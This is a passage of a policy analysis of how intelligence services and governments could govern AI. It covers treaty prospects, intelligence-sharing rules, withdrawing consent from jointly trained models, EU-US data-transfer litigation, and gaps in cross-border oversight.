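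In November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). The Council of Europe took more than five years to get from its first decision to a treaty that states could sign, so a new treaty would almost certainly miss Guterres's deadline, though a declaration could meet it.

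### Will AI follow the path of cyber operations?

Deeks's 2023 forecast explains much of this record by comparing how states have handled nuclear weapons and hostile cyber operations. The nuclear powers negotiated binding limits on weapons that are expensive, few in number and fairly easy to count. Two decades of UN talks on hostile cyber operations have produced voluntary norms but no treaty that limits what a state's own hackers may do. AI for national security resembles cyber tools more than missiles because it is software that a state can copy, alter and hide, and many states and firms can build it.

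Deeks infers from the cyber record that states will put less effort into binding rules. She expects small groups of like-minded states to develop AI tools in line with their own values, and to rely on espionage, covert action, sanctions and criminal prosecution to counter what they regard as misuse by adversaries.

Most events since 2023 fit Deeks's forecast. The Council of Europe's convention lets parties exclude national security, the EU kept its own exclusion for national security when it reopened the AI Act, and neither superpower still supports the military declarations. But the forecast is hard to refute because Deeks makes an exception for an international crisis, so a treaty that followed a serious AI incident would fit it too.

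Deeks may have been too hopeful in seeing small groups of friendly states as the natural place for progress, since quarrels among such states held back even a non-binding text in A Coruña. National rules have also been unstable. The Trump administration revoked its predecessor's policy on AI safety (Irion, 2026, *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?*), and any partner that had relied on that policy had no say in the decision.

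The cyber comparison also supports treaties more than it first appears to. The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 parties as of June 2026. A second treaty, the UN Convention against Cybercrime, opened for signature in October 2025. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* shows that Australia, Austria and Belarus signed on the same day and that Azerbaijan ratified within six months. Both treaties help states pursue criminals, but neither stops a state's own services from breaking into foreign networks. If AI follows the same path, broad treaties on its criminal misuse are quite plausible, even while states refuse to limit their own intelligence services.

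### The case for broad treaties

Even if Deeks's forecast is right, national rules and small alliances mostly protect insiders. Someone in Kenya, for example, gains nothing from American safeguards for Americans or from a Five Eyes agreement about Five Eyes citizens. Irion, a law professor in Amsterdam, observes that the US Constitution restricts surveillance of communications within the country, while US law expressly authorises the interception of foreigners' communications abroad. Even Anthropic, in its dispute with the US Defense Department, objected to surveillance only inside the United States. Foreigners are the main targets of a foreign-intelligence service, but they cannot vote for the legislators who write its rules.

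Irion therefore argues for binding multilateral rules that require states to respect privacy and confidential communications when they use AI. Irion would also limit national-security exceptions to national defence, excluding wars of aggression. Consent would be difficult to secure because the states with the most capable services would give up the most. The United States has signed the Council of Europe's convention, but it might well have refused to sign a version that covered the NSA. Irion's answer is to use bargaining power. The EU, for instance, could insist in talks with the United States that Europeans' data receive the same safeguards as Americans'.

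Treaties also tend to outlast governments. The United States endorsed the REAIM documents of 2023 and 2024 but declined to endorse the next one. Declining required no formal step and broke no obligation. A state can also leave a treaty, but it usually has to give notice, and its domestic law stays in place until someone changes it.

Secrecy need not prevent a treaty on intelligence services' use of AI. Convention 108+ requires independent supervision of intelligence services without requiring any state to describe its tools or targets. An AI treaty could similarly require each party to give an independent body access to its services' models and the power to test them, while leaving the models, data and results to classified arrangements between services. States without independent overseers could sign such a treaty and ignore it, so it would mainly bind democracies. Even so, a British analyst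 who received an assessment from a Canadian service's model would know that someone outside that service had a legal right to inspect the model.

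## Sharing intelligence and the AI models built from it

A treaty or memorandum can set general terms for what intelligence services may exchange, but officials still decide case by case what to send. The third party rule lets the supplier keep some control over a report after sending it, but much less over an AI model trained on that report.

### How a report reaches a partner

Suppose Poland's military intelligence service asks the United States about a Russian brigade near the Polish border. *Improving U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Allies and Partners* (Byman, 2025), a study for the Washington research centre CSIS, describes the American procedure for handling such a request.

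The agency that produced the intelligence decides whether to release it, because it knows best what it would lose if the source were exposed. A US directive allows release when it is lawful, clearly serves the national interest, and is for a specific purpose and generally a limited time. If a report draws on both NSA intercepts and a CIA source, both agencies have to agree. They are supposed to reply within seven working days, but one US official told Byman that the process "can be a day, it can be a month". An agency that won't release the full report can write a tearline, a version without the details that would give away the source. Poland might then learn that a brigade has moved without learning how the US found out.

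Officials mark an intelligence document with its classification level and the countries that may receive it. On some US systems, an officer can pick an ally from a menu, but others don't offer this option. Even after approval to share the document, the two countries' networks may not connect.

When the United States shares an intelligence document with Poland, the third party rule applies. Polish officials may brief their ministers on it, but they need American consent to use it for something new, such as a prosecution. A country can also set limits before it shares intelligence. In 2025, Canada told the United States that it did not want its intelligence used to target boats for deadly strikes, though it planned to keep helping the US Coast Guard intercept suspected drug boats in the Caribbean. *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns*, a CNN report carried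 by the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian, attributes this to unnamed sources.

If Poland wants to pass the document to Lithuania, it has to ask the Americans again. Partners of the United States that have no agreement with each other often send information through Washington instead. Japan and South Korea did this until 2016, when they signed an agreement to share military intelligence on North Korea directly. Nothing in the document itself enforces these rules, so the Americans would probably learn of a breach only from a leak or another partner.

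### Why American officers default to "not releasable"

Much US intelligence never reaches foreign partners because it is marked NOFORN, short for "not releasable to foreign nationals". Even officials from other Five Eyes countries cannot see a document with this marking unless the responsible agency removes it. Under official policy, agencies are supposed to use such restrictions as little as possible, but Byman found that officers apply NOFORN almost automatically. Officers can be punished, and in rare cases prosecuted, for releasing something by mistake, but they face no penalty for withholding too much.

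The structure of the US system adds to this caution. Half of the 18 US intelligence organisations belong to the Defense Department, which has its own release rules. The analysts who apply those rules often have little training and many other duties. Reforms after the 11 September 2001 attacks brought agencies together in joint centres, where each now has a say in what a foreign colleague may see, so the strictest agency tends to prevail. One foreign official told Byman that information from their own service was later marked NOFORN.

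Byman held more than 35 interviews with current and former officials and experts from the United States and allied countries, and took most examples from Australia, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Byman identified five obstacles: bureaucracy, distrust, poor security, incompatible organisations and computer systems, and partners' fear of depending on the United States. A 2016 study that Byman cites found that the United States supplied 85% of South Korea's intercepts and imagery on North Korea. Some South Koreans believe that Washington once used this position to mislead them by blaming North Korea for Pakistan's sale of nuclear material to Libya.

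The interviews were off the record, so readers cannot check who said what or how typical the complaints are. Byman asked mainly about problems, particularly those the United States could fix, although most interviewees also stressed the value of existing sharing. The study does not measure how often officers use NOFORN wrongly, and Byman accepts that nobody can know what more sharing would have achieved. His account of the incentives is still convincing because American and foreign officials independently described the same one-sided penalties.

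Byman recommends removing NOFORN from most finished reports for trusted partners, once editors have taken out references to sources. Ordinary NOFORN documents would also become releasable automatically if an agency missed a deadline. This would give agencies a reason to act on time, but an understaffed office might let documents become releasable without review. Agencies also have reason to be cautious because Russian spies have repeatedly penetrated Poland's services since the Cold War, and Russia and China are far better at stealing secrets than the jihadist groups that shaped American sharing after 2001.

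### Groups, and the problem of cheating

Sharing within a group is harder still. The intelligence scholar Jennifer Sims, whom Byman quotes, argues that the least trusted member generally determines the quality of the exchange. A service that would give raw intercepts to one partner but only summaries to another will give both summaries when it has to share with them together. NATO members, for example, hesitate to share with the whole alliance because Turkey and Hungary have cooperated with Russia.

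The Five Eyes are the main exception, but they have had decades of joint operations and shared facilities, and have reportedly agreed not to spy on each other. Byman suggests smaller groups for particular targets, such as a group on China that would include Japan, South Korea and some of the Five Eyes. A small group excludes the least trusted states, but those states may be the closest to the target.

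The political scientist James Igoe Walsh argues in *The International Politics of Intelligence Sharing* (2010) that sharing intelligence is difficult because either side can cheat. A supplier can distort or withhold what it knows, a recipient can pass material on or misuse it, and each has trouble catching the other. Walsh's remedy is a hierarchy in which the stronger state helps pay for and partly directs the weaker state's intelligence work, which makes cheating easier to detect. The weaker state accepts this supervision in return for intelligence, money or protection.

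Some of the history fits Walsh's account. Australia had to improve its facilities and its defences against spies before the United States would share more, and Japan did the same to get sensitive American satellite-tracking equipment. Americans and Australians also work side by side at Pine Gap, a joint base in central Australia. But hierarchy does little about cheating by the stronger state, because the weaker one cannot supervise it in return.

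### A model trained on five services' records

Trained models make it harder to detect cheating and withdraw consent. In a hypothetical case, five services, A to E, pool 5 million intercepted messages and train a model to pick out those about arms smuggling. E supplied 600,000 of the messages, or 12%. A year later, E's parliament objects to how the partners are using the model. E might withdraw its consent altogether, or let the partners keep searching for smugglers but forbid them to use the model to choose targets for air strikes.

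The partners can delete E's 600,000 messages, but the model has already learned from them. The only reliable way to remove the influence of particular documents is to retrain the whole model without them, as Feldman explains in *The Collection Fallacy*, a 2026 article in a US law journal.

Retraining on the remaining 4.4 million messages would remove E's influence, provided that the other services' records do not repeat E's intelligence. If the cost of training rises in proportion to the data, retraining costs 88% as much as the first run, and the services then have to test the model again. The model could lose almost no performance if E's messages resembled the others', or a lot if E was the only source of messages in some language. The services might also have to retrain often. If each of the five had a one-in-ten chance of withdrawing in any year, independently of the others, the chance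 of at least one withdrawal in a given year would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

The services could instead share a base model built from harmless data, and each could train its own add-on from its own messages. If E left, the others would delete its add-on and keep the rest. *Reconciling exports and sovereignty in the context of AI-enabled systems*, a paper Addad, Blanchette and colleagues wrote for Thales, recommends a similar arrangement, in which countries share a base model and adapt it with data they keep at home. Thales sells AI to armed forces, so the paper is more useful as a list of options than as proof that they work. Separate add-ons would miss patterns that appear only when the records are combined, such as a smuggler using one phone that appears in A's records and another that appears in E's.

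Addad and colleagues also recommend federated learning, in which each participant trains a common model on its own computers and sends only the resulting changes to be combined. The raw messages stay with each participant, but withdrawal is not much easier because E's contribution is still mixed into one model.

A third option is to leave the pooled messages out of training. They stay in a database, with labels that record who owns each message and what others may do with it. When an analyst asks a question, the system looks up the messages that the analyst may see and gives them to a model to summarise. If E withdraws, the operator deletes or blocks its messages, and they no longer appear in searches. Feldman considers this design legally safer, but points out that it is slower, needs a well-kept database and may perform worse than a model trained for the task.

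| | One joint model, retrained | Separate add-ons | Search over labelled records |
|---|---|---|---|
| E withdraws completely | Train again on 4.4 million messages | Delete E's add-on | Delete or block E's messages |
| E forbids one use | Keep a second model, trained without E's data, for that use | Switch off E's add-on for that use | Leave E's messages out of those searches |
| Main weakness | Repeated cost of training and testing | Misses patterns across services | Slower, possibly less capable |
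| What may survive | Old reports and copies of the old model | Old reports and copies of the add-on | Old reports and saved summaries |

Search over labelled records is probably the best default for pooled intercepts, because it gives E roughly the same control as E has over a written report. However, it cannot replace training for every task. For example, a system that recognises tanks in drone footage has to learn what tanks look like.

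### Does acquiring a model mean collecting its data?

American lawyers have faced the related question of whether an agency that buys a commercial language model has collected the text it was trained on. Executive Order 12333, issued in 1981, governs most US intelligence work through guidelines that the attorney general approves for each agency. Under these guidelines, an agency has generally "collected" information once it receives it. The guidelines then limit how long the agency may keep information about Americans, how staff may search it and who else may see it. Commercial language models are trained on huge amounts of text about Americans, so an agency could hardly comply with these limits if buying a model counted as collecting that text.

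Under interim guidance that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued in November 2024, acquiring a model is not in itself collection. Whether it counts as collection depends on the facts, especially whether the agency can access the training data in its original form and whether it is authorised and intends to do so. Feldman agrees with this part but objects to what the guidance requires when an agency trains a model further on its own data. The agency must then follow the guidelines' rules on searching, keeping and sharing that data. The Defense Department may keep some information about Americans for no more than five years, so one expired document might force it to discard an entire model. According to Feldman, the requirement pushes agencies towards commercial models that they cannot inspect.

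Feldman proposes to exempt models that can be shown not to reproduce personal information, and to regulate what users see rather than what a model has learned from. The difficulty of deleting data could equally be a reason to be more careful before training. The proposal would also do little for foreign partners, whose consent covers use as well as disclosure. In the hypothetical case, E objects to helping choose targets for air strikes, and a model can help choose them without repeating any of E's messages.

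US rules barely address sharing models with foreign partners. Under the Intelligence Community's *Artificial Intelligence*, a directive based on a presidential memorandum of October 2024, the chief AI officer is to help share AI with foreign partners "when appropriate" and under existing policy, which presumably means the same release procedure as for reports. The directive as first issued does not explain what happens to a model when a foreign partner withdraws consent. The interim guidance does not cover sharing a model after an agency has modified it, according to *Interim Guidance on Foundation AI models issued by the Intelligence Community*, a summary of its rules. The office promised to review the guidance every six months, but Feldman found no published revision.

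The directive's rule on markings could matter more to allies. Each agency must judge whether a model could reveal or recreate classified data it has been exposed to. If it could, all of its output normally takes the most restrictive markings of any of that data, though staff may apply different ones if classification guidance supports this. One NOFORN document could therefore make all of a model's output NOFORN. An agency that wants to share its results might do better to build a second model from releasable data only. Addad and colleagues propose such export versions for military AI.

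The directive also requires agencies to tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the intelligence they receive, unless security prevents it. If the rule also applies to foreign recipients, it would reduce the risk of circular confirmation.

### Ukraine's battlefield images

Britain and Ukraine have tried to share training data at some scale. On 24 August 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy signed an AI partnership in Kyiv that gives Britain access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs. The platform was built around 5 million labelled battlefield images, according to the Jerusalem Post (2026). Thousands of cameras and infrared sensors supply images of tanks, artillery, drones and soldiers. Ukraine's defence ministry says models trained on this data already find about 70% of enemy targets in real time.

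In the *Joint Declaration of Intent* published by the UK government, Britain and Ukraine promise to respect "the sovereignty of each Party's assets and data". The declaration also provides for safeguards on data, intellectual property and exports under national law. The two governments will extend the partnership's outputs to trusted allies "by mutual agreement", a condition much like the third party rule. If Britain wanted to give Poland a target-recognition model trained on Ukrainian images, it would need Ukraine's consent. But the declaration is not legally binding, and it does not define "outputs" or say whether Britain must stop using a model if Ukraine withdraws. The governments promised further arrangements within a few months, which could fill these gaps.

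Ukraine's defence minister has said that the platform lets partners train models without handing over sensitive data. If that works, Ukraine can cut off further training at any time, but it would have no such control over models that British firms had already trained and taken home.

The range of uses is already wide. A defence source told Rozouvan (2026) that Britain is considering the data for "decision support and target identification" (*UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*). One pilot project uses Ukrainian data to turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* describes the first use as protecting a British defence site from "protestors and hostile actors", with airports, prisons and railways as later possibilities. Ukraine may well have agreed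 to these uses, but a service supplying sensitive intelligence would want a much narrower list of permitted uses.

Battlefield images are also easier to share than intercepts because a picture of a Russian tank reveals little about a secret source. Ukraine gets British research in return. Germany has a separate memorandum with Ukraine on combat data, according to UNITED24 Media's *Germany Taps Ukraine's Battlefield Data in Landmark Defense AI Deal*. These arrangements do not make services much more likely to pool raw intercepts to train a model.

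### When partners stop sharing

Suppliers can always stop, and several have done so since early 2025.

| Date | Supplier | Recipient | What the supplier held back | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | United States | Ukraine | Intelligence for the war | US officials confirmed it |
| October 2025 | Netherlands | United States | Some intelligence, case by case | Dutch service chiefs confirmed it |
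| Autumn 2025 | United Kingdom | United States | Intelligence on suspected drug boats | Unnamed sources; Britain declined to comment |
| November 2025 | Colombia | United States | Law-enforcement intelligence | President's public order |
| October 2026 | United States | Ukraine | Missile warnings | Ukraine reported it; the US denied it |

The pause that began on 5 March 2025 followed a public quarrel between President Trump and Zelenskyy. CIA director John Ratcliffe confirmed the pause, saying that Trump had doubted Zelenskyy's commitment to peace, as Dawn reported in *US suspends intelligence sharing with Ukraine* (2025). On 11 March, Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a month-long ceasefire and the United States agreed to resume sharing, according to Michigan Public (2025). Director of national intelligence Tulsi Gabbard confirmed on 12 March that the pause had ended, according to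 the Kyiv Independent's *US resumes sharing intelligence with Ukraine, Gabbard confirms* (2025).

The October 2026 case is less clear. Two European officials told CNN that Washington had threatened to suspend sharing unless Ukraine stopped its deep strikes on Russian energy sites, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Trump administration threatens to cut intelligence sharing and weapons sales to Ukraine* (2026). Ballistic missiles then hit Kyiv for about a week without the usual advance warning. Murdoch's *US restores ballistic missile warnings to Ukraine* (2026) reports that Zelenskyy later said the warnings had resumed. Secretary of State Marco Rubio rejected this account in Euronews' *Rubio denies there was any pause in US intel sharing with Ukraine* (2026). These statements do not establish whether the United States withheld the warnings deliberately.

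The Dutch and British restrictions instead limited what smaller partners shared with the United States. The heads of the two Dutch services said publicly that they now decide case by case what to tell the Americans, because they worry about political misuse of intelligence and human-rights violations. They could not rule out that raw data about Dutch citizens still reaches the United States, according to DutchNews' *Dutch intelligence services now share less information with US* (2025). Meanwhile, the Dutch services were exchanging more intelligence, including raw data, with a group of northern European partners.

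Britain reportedly stopped sharing intelligence on suspected drug boats because it considered the American strikes on them illegal. If the report is right, the suspension was limited to one use of the intelligence. The Washington Examiner's *UK stops sharing some intel with US over drug vessel strikes* (2025) notes that a government spokesperson declined to discuss intelligence matters. Himes and Castro (2025), two Democrats on the House intelligence committee, wrote to Gabbard to ask whether the reports about Britain, the Netherlands and Colombia were accurate. Just Security's *The International Law Obligation of States to Stop Intelligence Support* argues that states have a legal duty to withhold intelligence from such strikes.

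Ukraine was in a much weaker position than Britain. It could not quickly replace American missile warnings, so Washington could use them to press for changes in Ukrainian policy. Hierarchy in Walsh's sense did not protect Ukraine. An agreement could require a supplier to give notice before it stops sharing intelligence, or exempt warnings of attacks on civilians from any suspension, but a dependent partner would have few ways to enforce either term.

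Stopping intelligence sharing affects only future intelligence. Britain could refuse to tell the United States the position of the next suspected drug boat. But if it had earlier let the Americans train a model on years of British boat-tracking data, that model could have kept identifying suspected boats without new British intelligence. A service that may later object to how a partner uses its data therefore needs to agree with that partner, before training starts, on which uses it allows and who must delete the model if consent ends.

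## Making data transfers depend on another country's surveillance rules

A government that cannot bargain with another country's intelligence services can still restrict the personal data that country's companies receive. European Union law limits transfers of personal data to countries that protect it less well, and the EU's courts consider what a country's intelligence services may do with the data when they judge that protection. The United States rewrote its rules on intercepting foreigners' communications in 2022, partly to keep commercial data flowing from the EU.

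The EU does this through adequacy decisions, in which the European Commission finds that another country's law protects personal data to a standard "essentially equivalent" to the EU's own. Companies can then send customer or staff records there without further authorisation, as Malta's data-protection authority, the IDPC, explains in *European Court dismisses an action for annulment of the new framework* (2025). The Commission can withdraw a decision, and the EU's Court of Justice can annul it.

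### The two Schrems judgments

The Court of Justice has annulled two adequacy decisions for the United States, both in cases that began with the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems. The first decision, from 2000, covered companies that joined the Safe Harbor scheme. *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe* (Nash, 2025) explains that Safe Harbor relied on companies certifying their own compliance and did not change American surveillance powers. The court annulled the decision in 2015, in the judgment known as Schrems I.

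Its successor, the Privacy Shield of 2016, added an American ombudsperson to handle Europeans' complaints about surveillance. In Schrems II (2020), the court found that the ombudsperson lacked independence and could not give the intelligence services binding orders. It also found that American law still allowed disproportionate bulk access to Europeans' data.

Although neither judgment bound the NSA, both removed the simplest legal basis for transfers. Companies had to fall back on standard contract terms or internal group rules, which cost more and left them less certain of their legal position. They therefore had a reason to press the US government to change its intelligence rules.

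### Executive Order 14086

President Biden responded with *Executive Order 14086* (2022), which limits signals intelligence and gives some foreigners a way to complain. Before collecting intelligence, an agency must consider less intrusive sources and determine that the collection is necessary for an approved intelligence priority. The collection must also be proportionate, meaning its effect on people's privacy must not outweigh the importance of the priority. The test applies to everyone "regardless of their nationality".

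Stricter limits apply to bulk collection, in which an agency takes large quantities of data without using search terms. Suppose the NSA wants all the traffic on a cable to find a ransomware group. It must determine that it could not reasonably get the information through a narrower search, such as one for the group's known addresses. Even then, it may not search the traffic for a foreign government's negotiating position, which is a legitimate aim of targeted collection but not one of the six purposes for which agencies may use bulk data.

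A German who suspects unlawful American surveillance complains through a public authority in Germany. The authority passes the complaint to the Civil Liberties Protection Officer, who works for the US director of national intelligence and can order a remedy. Either the complainant or the intelligence agency can then ask the Data Protection Review Court to review the case. Three judges examine the classified file, while an advocate with a security clearance argues for the complainant's interests. The judges' decision binds the agency. The complainant learns only that the review either found no violation or led to a remedy, not whether any surveillance took place.

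The order also allows the US attorney general to open the complaints process only to states whose laws require appropriate safeguards for Americans' data. The order's general limits on collection protect Kenyans, for example, but Kenyans cannot use the complaints process unless the attorney general designates Kenya.

On the strength of these changes, the Commission adopted its third adequacy decision, for the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, on 10 July 2023.

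| Framework | Period | What it offered on surveillance | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbor | 2000–2015 | Nothing substantial | Annulled in Schrems I |
| Privacy Shield | 2016–2020 | An ombudsperson for complaints | Annulled in Schrems II |
| Data Privacy Framework | Since 2023 | Limits on collection and a review court | Upheld in 2025; appeal pending |

### The Latombe case

Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the General Court, the EU's lower court, to annul the 2023 decision. He argued that the Data Protection Review Court depended on the executive and that American agencies could collect data in bulk without prior approval from a court or independent authority. The General Court rejected both arguments on 3 September 2025.

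According to *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection* (Pingen and Wahl, 2025), the General Court noted that the attorney general appoints the review court's judges after consulting an oversight board that functions independently, and can dismiss them only for good cause. It held that EU law requires equivalent protection, not identical institutions, so the review court could be created by executive order rather than by Congress. It also held that bulk collection did not need prior approval because the review court could examine it afterwards.

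The General Court judged the framework as it stood in July 2023, before President Trump returned to office. That may help the appeal, because the Court of Justice has previously assessed adequacy decisions on the law and facts at the time of the appeal, as Allioui (2025) points out in *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*.

Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025), he again challenges the review court's independence, its creation by executive order and the lack of prior approval for bulk collection. He also objects that the president can secretly add to the purposes for which agencies may use bulk data. The order does allow this if publishing an addition would endanger national security.

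The United States is a party to the appeal. Microsoft has also joined the litigation on the Commission's side, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft поможет Еврокомиссии отстоять механизм передачи данных из ЕС в США* (2026). In *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, Duball (2026) reported that the appeal was still pending in mid-November 2026 and that Schrems's lawyers were drafting a separate challenge.

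### An oversight board with one member

The General Court relied on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), which reviews American intelligence programmes and can see classified material. The 2022 order gives the board a say in choosing the review court's judges. The order also encourages the board to check the agencies' new procedures and to report each year on how they handle complaints.

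The PCLOB should have five members and needs three to conduct oversight business. In 2025 Trump removed its three Democrats, leaving one Republican, Beth Williams, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). Two of the Democrats sued. A district court ruled for them in May 2025, but the D.C. Circuit appeals court suspended that ruling on 1 July (*LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025). The appeals court then put the case on hold pending the Supreme Court's decision in Trump v. Slaughter, which concerned the removal of a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) member, according to a case summary of the same name by Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues (2025).

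The Supreme Court sided with Trump on 29 June 2026. The PCLOB case was still open in November, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the appeals court to protect the board.

The board's staff still publish reports. PCLOB's *Review of Policies and Procedures Implementing Enhanced Safeguards* (2025) covers the procedures that agencies updated under the order. Another report, from April 2026, praised a major surveillance law, and civil-liberties groups dismissed it as the view of one member. Williams also still represents the board in Europe. She met the EU's justice commissioner in July 2026 to discuss the board's role in the framework, according to PCLOB's *Events and Press*.

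The complaints process opened in July 2023, and by November 2025 the Civil Liberties Protection Officer had received one qualifying complaint, which was still pending. PCLOB (2025) therefore could not certify that the process worked as the order requires. People who don't know they are under secret surveillance have little reason to complain, so the low number is almost no evidence of how often agencies break the rules.

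Louisa Klingvall, a Commission official, told a conference in November 2026 that Slaughter chiefly concerns the commercial side of the framework, where the FTC polices companies. That is true of the ruling's immediate subject, but the same reasoning could let a president remove members of the review court and the PCLOB at will, because both are also executive bodies. *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, published by Schrems's organisation noyb, makes a similar argument, noting that the review court's independence rests only on an order the president can change at any moment. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities, asked the Commission in July to review the framework.

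### What Big Brother Watch requires of European services

European services answer to a different court, the European Court of Human Rights, which belongs to the Council of Europe rather than the EU. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), a case about GCHQ's bulk interception, the court held that states may intercept communications in bulk only with "end-to-end safeguards". An independent body must authorise the interception at the outset. National law must set out the permitted grounds for interception, how staff select and examine messages, when they may share them and when they must delete them. Independent bodies must supervise the process and be able to review it afterwards.

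Britain's system failed in three respects: no independent body authorised the interception, the warrant applications did not state the categories of search terms, and staff could use terms linked to a particular person without prior internal approval. It also gave journalists' confidential material too little protection.

The court also set conditions for sharing material with foreign services. A service may send a partner only material that it collected lawfully, and must ensure that the partner can store it securely and restrict its onward disclosure. The partner does not need equivalent laws, and the sender does not need a new assurance before each transfer, but an independent body must be able to check the transfers. A service that receives foreign intercepts needs rules that prevent it from using a partner to get around its own country's law. The court found Britain's rules on receiving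 intelligence adequate.

The Data Brief's *Bulk intercept of electronic communications violates right to privacy* (2021) explains that the judges divided interception into four stages and considered each more intrusive than the one before. This scheme only partly fits AI.

| Stage | Conventional practice | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Interception and first storage | Computers copy traffic and discard much of it | Services may want to keep more as training data |
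| Filtering | Computers search for phone numbers, addresses or other terms | A model can sort messages by meaning, without fixed terms |
| Examination | Analysts read what the search found | A model can read and summarise everything first |
| Further storage and use | Staff keep, share or delete messages and reports | A trained model may retain what it learned from deleted messages |

The judgment's requirements for independent authorisation and supervision can be applied to AI without much difficulty, but its requirements on search terms are harder to apply. If an analyst asks a model to find people who seem to be planning an attack, there may be no name or phone number for anyone to approve. An authorising body could instead approve the task and the model's measured error rate, but the judgment does not require this.

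It is also unclear whether a message counts as examined when only a model has read it. If such a message doesn't count, a service could profile a million people under the lighter safeguards for filtering. Treating machine reading as examination seems closer to the court's purpose, since a profile can expose someone's private life before any analyst opens it. It is similarly unclear whether the sharing rules cover a model trained on intercepts, especially one that cannot reproduce the original messages.

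### The OECD declaration

The OECD's 2022 declaration on government access to company-held data sets out seven principles meant to reflect what democracies have in common. Access needs a basis in law and a legitimate aim, and intrusive access needs stricter prior approval. Only authorised staff should handle the data. Governments should be open about the rules, provide effective oversight and give people a means of redress. The signatories also promise to count a country's respect for these principles in its favour when they decide on data transfers.

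The declaration gives officials in different countries a shared checklist, but it changed few laws because its drafters took the principles from members' existing rules. It has no court or complaints process of its own. It covers data that companies hold, so a service that taps a foreign cable without a company's help is largely outside it. A state could also follow all seven principles when it obtains phone records and then train a model on those records for a purpose that nobody reviews.

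### The charge of double standards

American officials and lawyers have long objected that the EU demands more of the United States than of its own members. Under the EU's founding treaty, national security remains the "sole responsibility" of each member state, and European services intercept communications in bulk too. Data can move from Spain to France without an adequacy decision, regardless of what French intelligence may do with it.

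Europeans reply that their own services also answer to courts. In the La Quadrature du Net judgment of October 2020, the Court of Justice applied EU law to national rules that make telecoms companies retain data for intelligence purposes. A service that works without a company's help must still comply with the European Convention on Human Rights. Allioui notes that member states struggle to meet the Court of Justice's demands, which suggests that its standards constrain EU countries as well as foreign ones.

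This reply is stronger on principle than on consequences. A member state that loses in court still receives data from the rest of the EU, while the United States could lose its adequacy decision. Legal control can also be slow. The Big Brother Watch judgment came eight years after Edward Snowden revealed the programmes, and it concerned a British system that had since been replaced. But the double standard currently favours the Americans on prior approval. Britain broke the Convention partly because no independent body authorised its bulk interception, while the General Court accepted American bulk collection without such authorisation.

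### Why it worked, and why it may not work for AI

The EU could set conditions on its own data exports without American consent, whereas treaty negotiators had to exclude national security to attract signatures. The Commission also could not settle for a weak deal indefinitely. It approved two, and a private citizen's cases led to the annulment of both. Companies bore the consequences, and more than 3,700 organisations now take part in the framework.

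Biden could also respond without Senate ratification, which made the change quick but easy to reverse. Trump revoked more than 80 executive orders on the first day of his second term, according to Nash, but left this one in place. Nash thinks a president is unlikely to revoke it unless he or she wants to give up the adequacy decision, so trade interests may protect the order better than the law does. The removals at the PCLOB show that a president can weaken the safeguards without changing the order.

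EU pressure was not the only cause of the changes in American rules. President Obama had already issued a directive on signals intelligence in 2014, after the Snowden disclosures, and the 2022 order built on the procedures that agencies adopted under that directive. The evidence that American rules changed is also much stronger than the evidence that the NSA now collects less.

Extending this approach to AI would be harder, partly because much intelligence AI does not depend on European personal data. Restricting the transfer of customer records would not give the EU influence over a model used to find missile sites in satellite images. The order covers only signals intelligence, so it does not limit what agencies buy from data brokers. European governments may also have less bargaining power over AI because they want access to American frontier models.

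The Latombe case touched on automated decisions, but only commercial ones such as credit scoring. The General Court found that existing EU and American rules covered most of them. It did not decide what an intelligence service may use a model to infer about someone.

Even where the order applies, its remedies suit databases better than AI models. They include deleting unlawfully collected data, deleting the results of improper searches and recalling intelligence reports. The order does not mention retraining or deleting a model trained on the data, and it requires any remedy to disrupt intelligence operations as little as possible. But the list of remedies is not exhaustive, so the review court could order an agency to stop using such a model. The Commission could ask the US government to confirm this in its next review of the framework. That would not require a treaty or a new American law.

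## Reviewing intelligence work that crosses borders

An order to stop using a model helps only if an independent body finds out how intelligence services have used it. That is difficult when services from two countries work on the same data, because each oversight body can normally inspect only its own country's service. about:intel's *Oversight Cooperation* calls this an "accountability mismatch".

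### How the gap opens

Suppose service A holds the phone records of 50,000 people who passed through a port, and wants to find arms smugglers among them. It has no suitable AI system, so it sends the records to service B in another country. B's model flags 518 people. B returns their names as leads, and A puts all of them under surveillance.

Suppose also that only 20 of the 50,000 are smugglers. The model finds 18 of them but also flags 1% of everyone else, or about 500 people. Roughly 97% of A's new targets are therefore not smugglers.

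| Step | A's oversight body | B's oversight body |
|---|---|---|
| A collects the records and sends them | Can check whether A acted lawfully | Can check whether B could lawfully receive them |
| B runs the records through its model | Sees nothing | Can inspect the model and its test results |
| B returns 518 names | Can read them if A shows it foreign material | Can check whether B could lawfully send them |
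| A puts the 518 people under surveillance | Can check A's reasons | Sees nothing |

A's overseer might approve the surveillance because the leads came from a trusted partner, while B's overseer might approve the model because wrongly flagging only 1% of people sounds accurate. A's overseer would need only that error rate to spot the problem, since wrongly flagging 1% of 50,000 people means 500 false leads.

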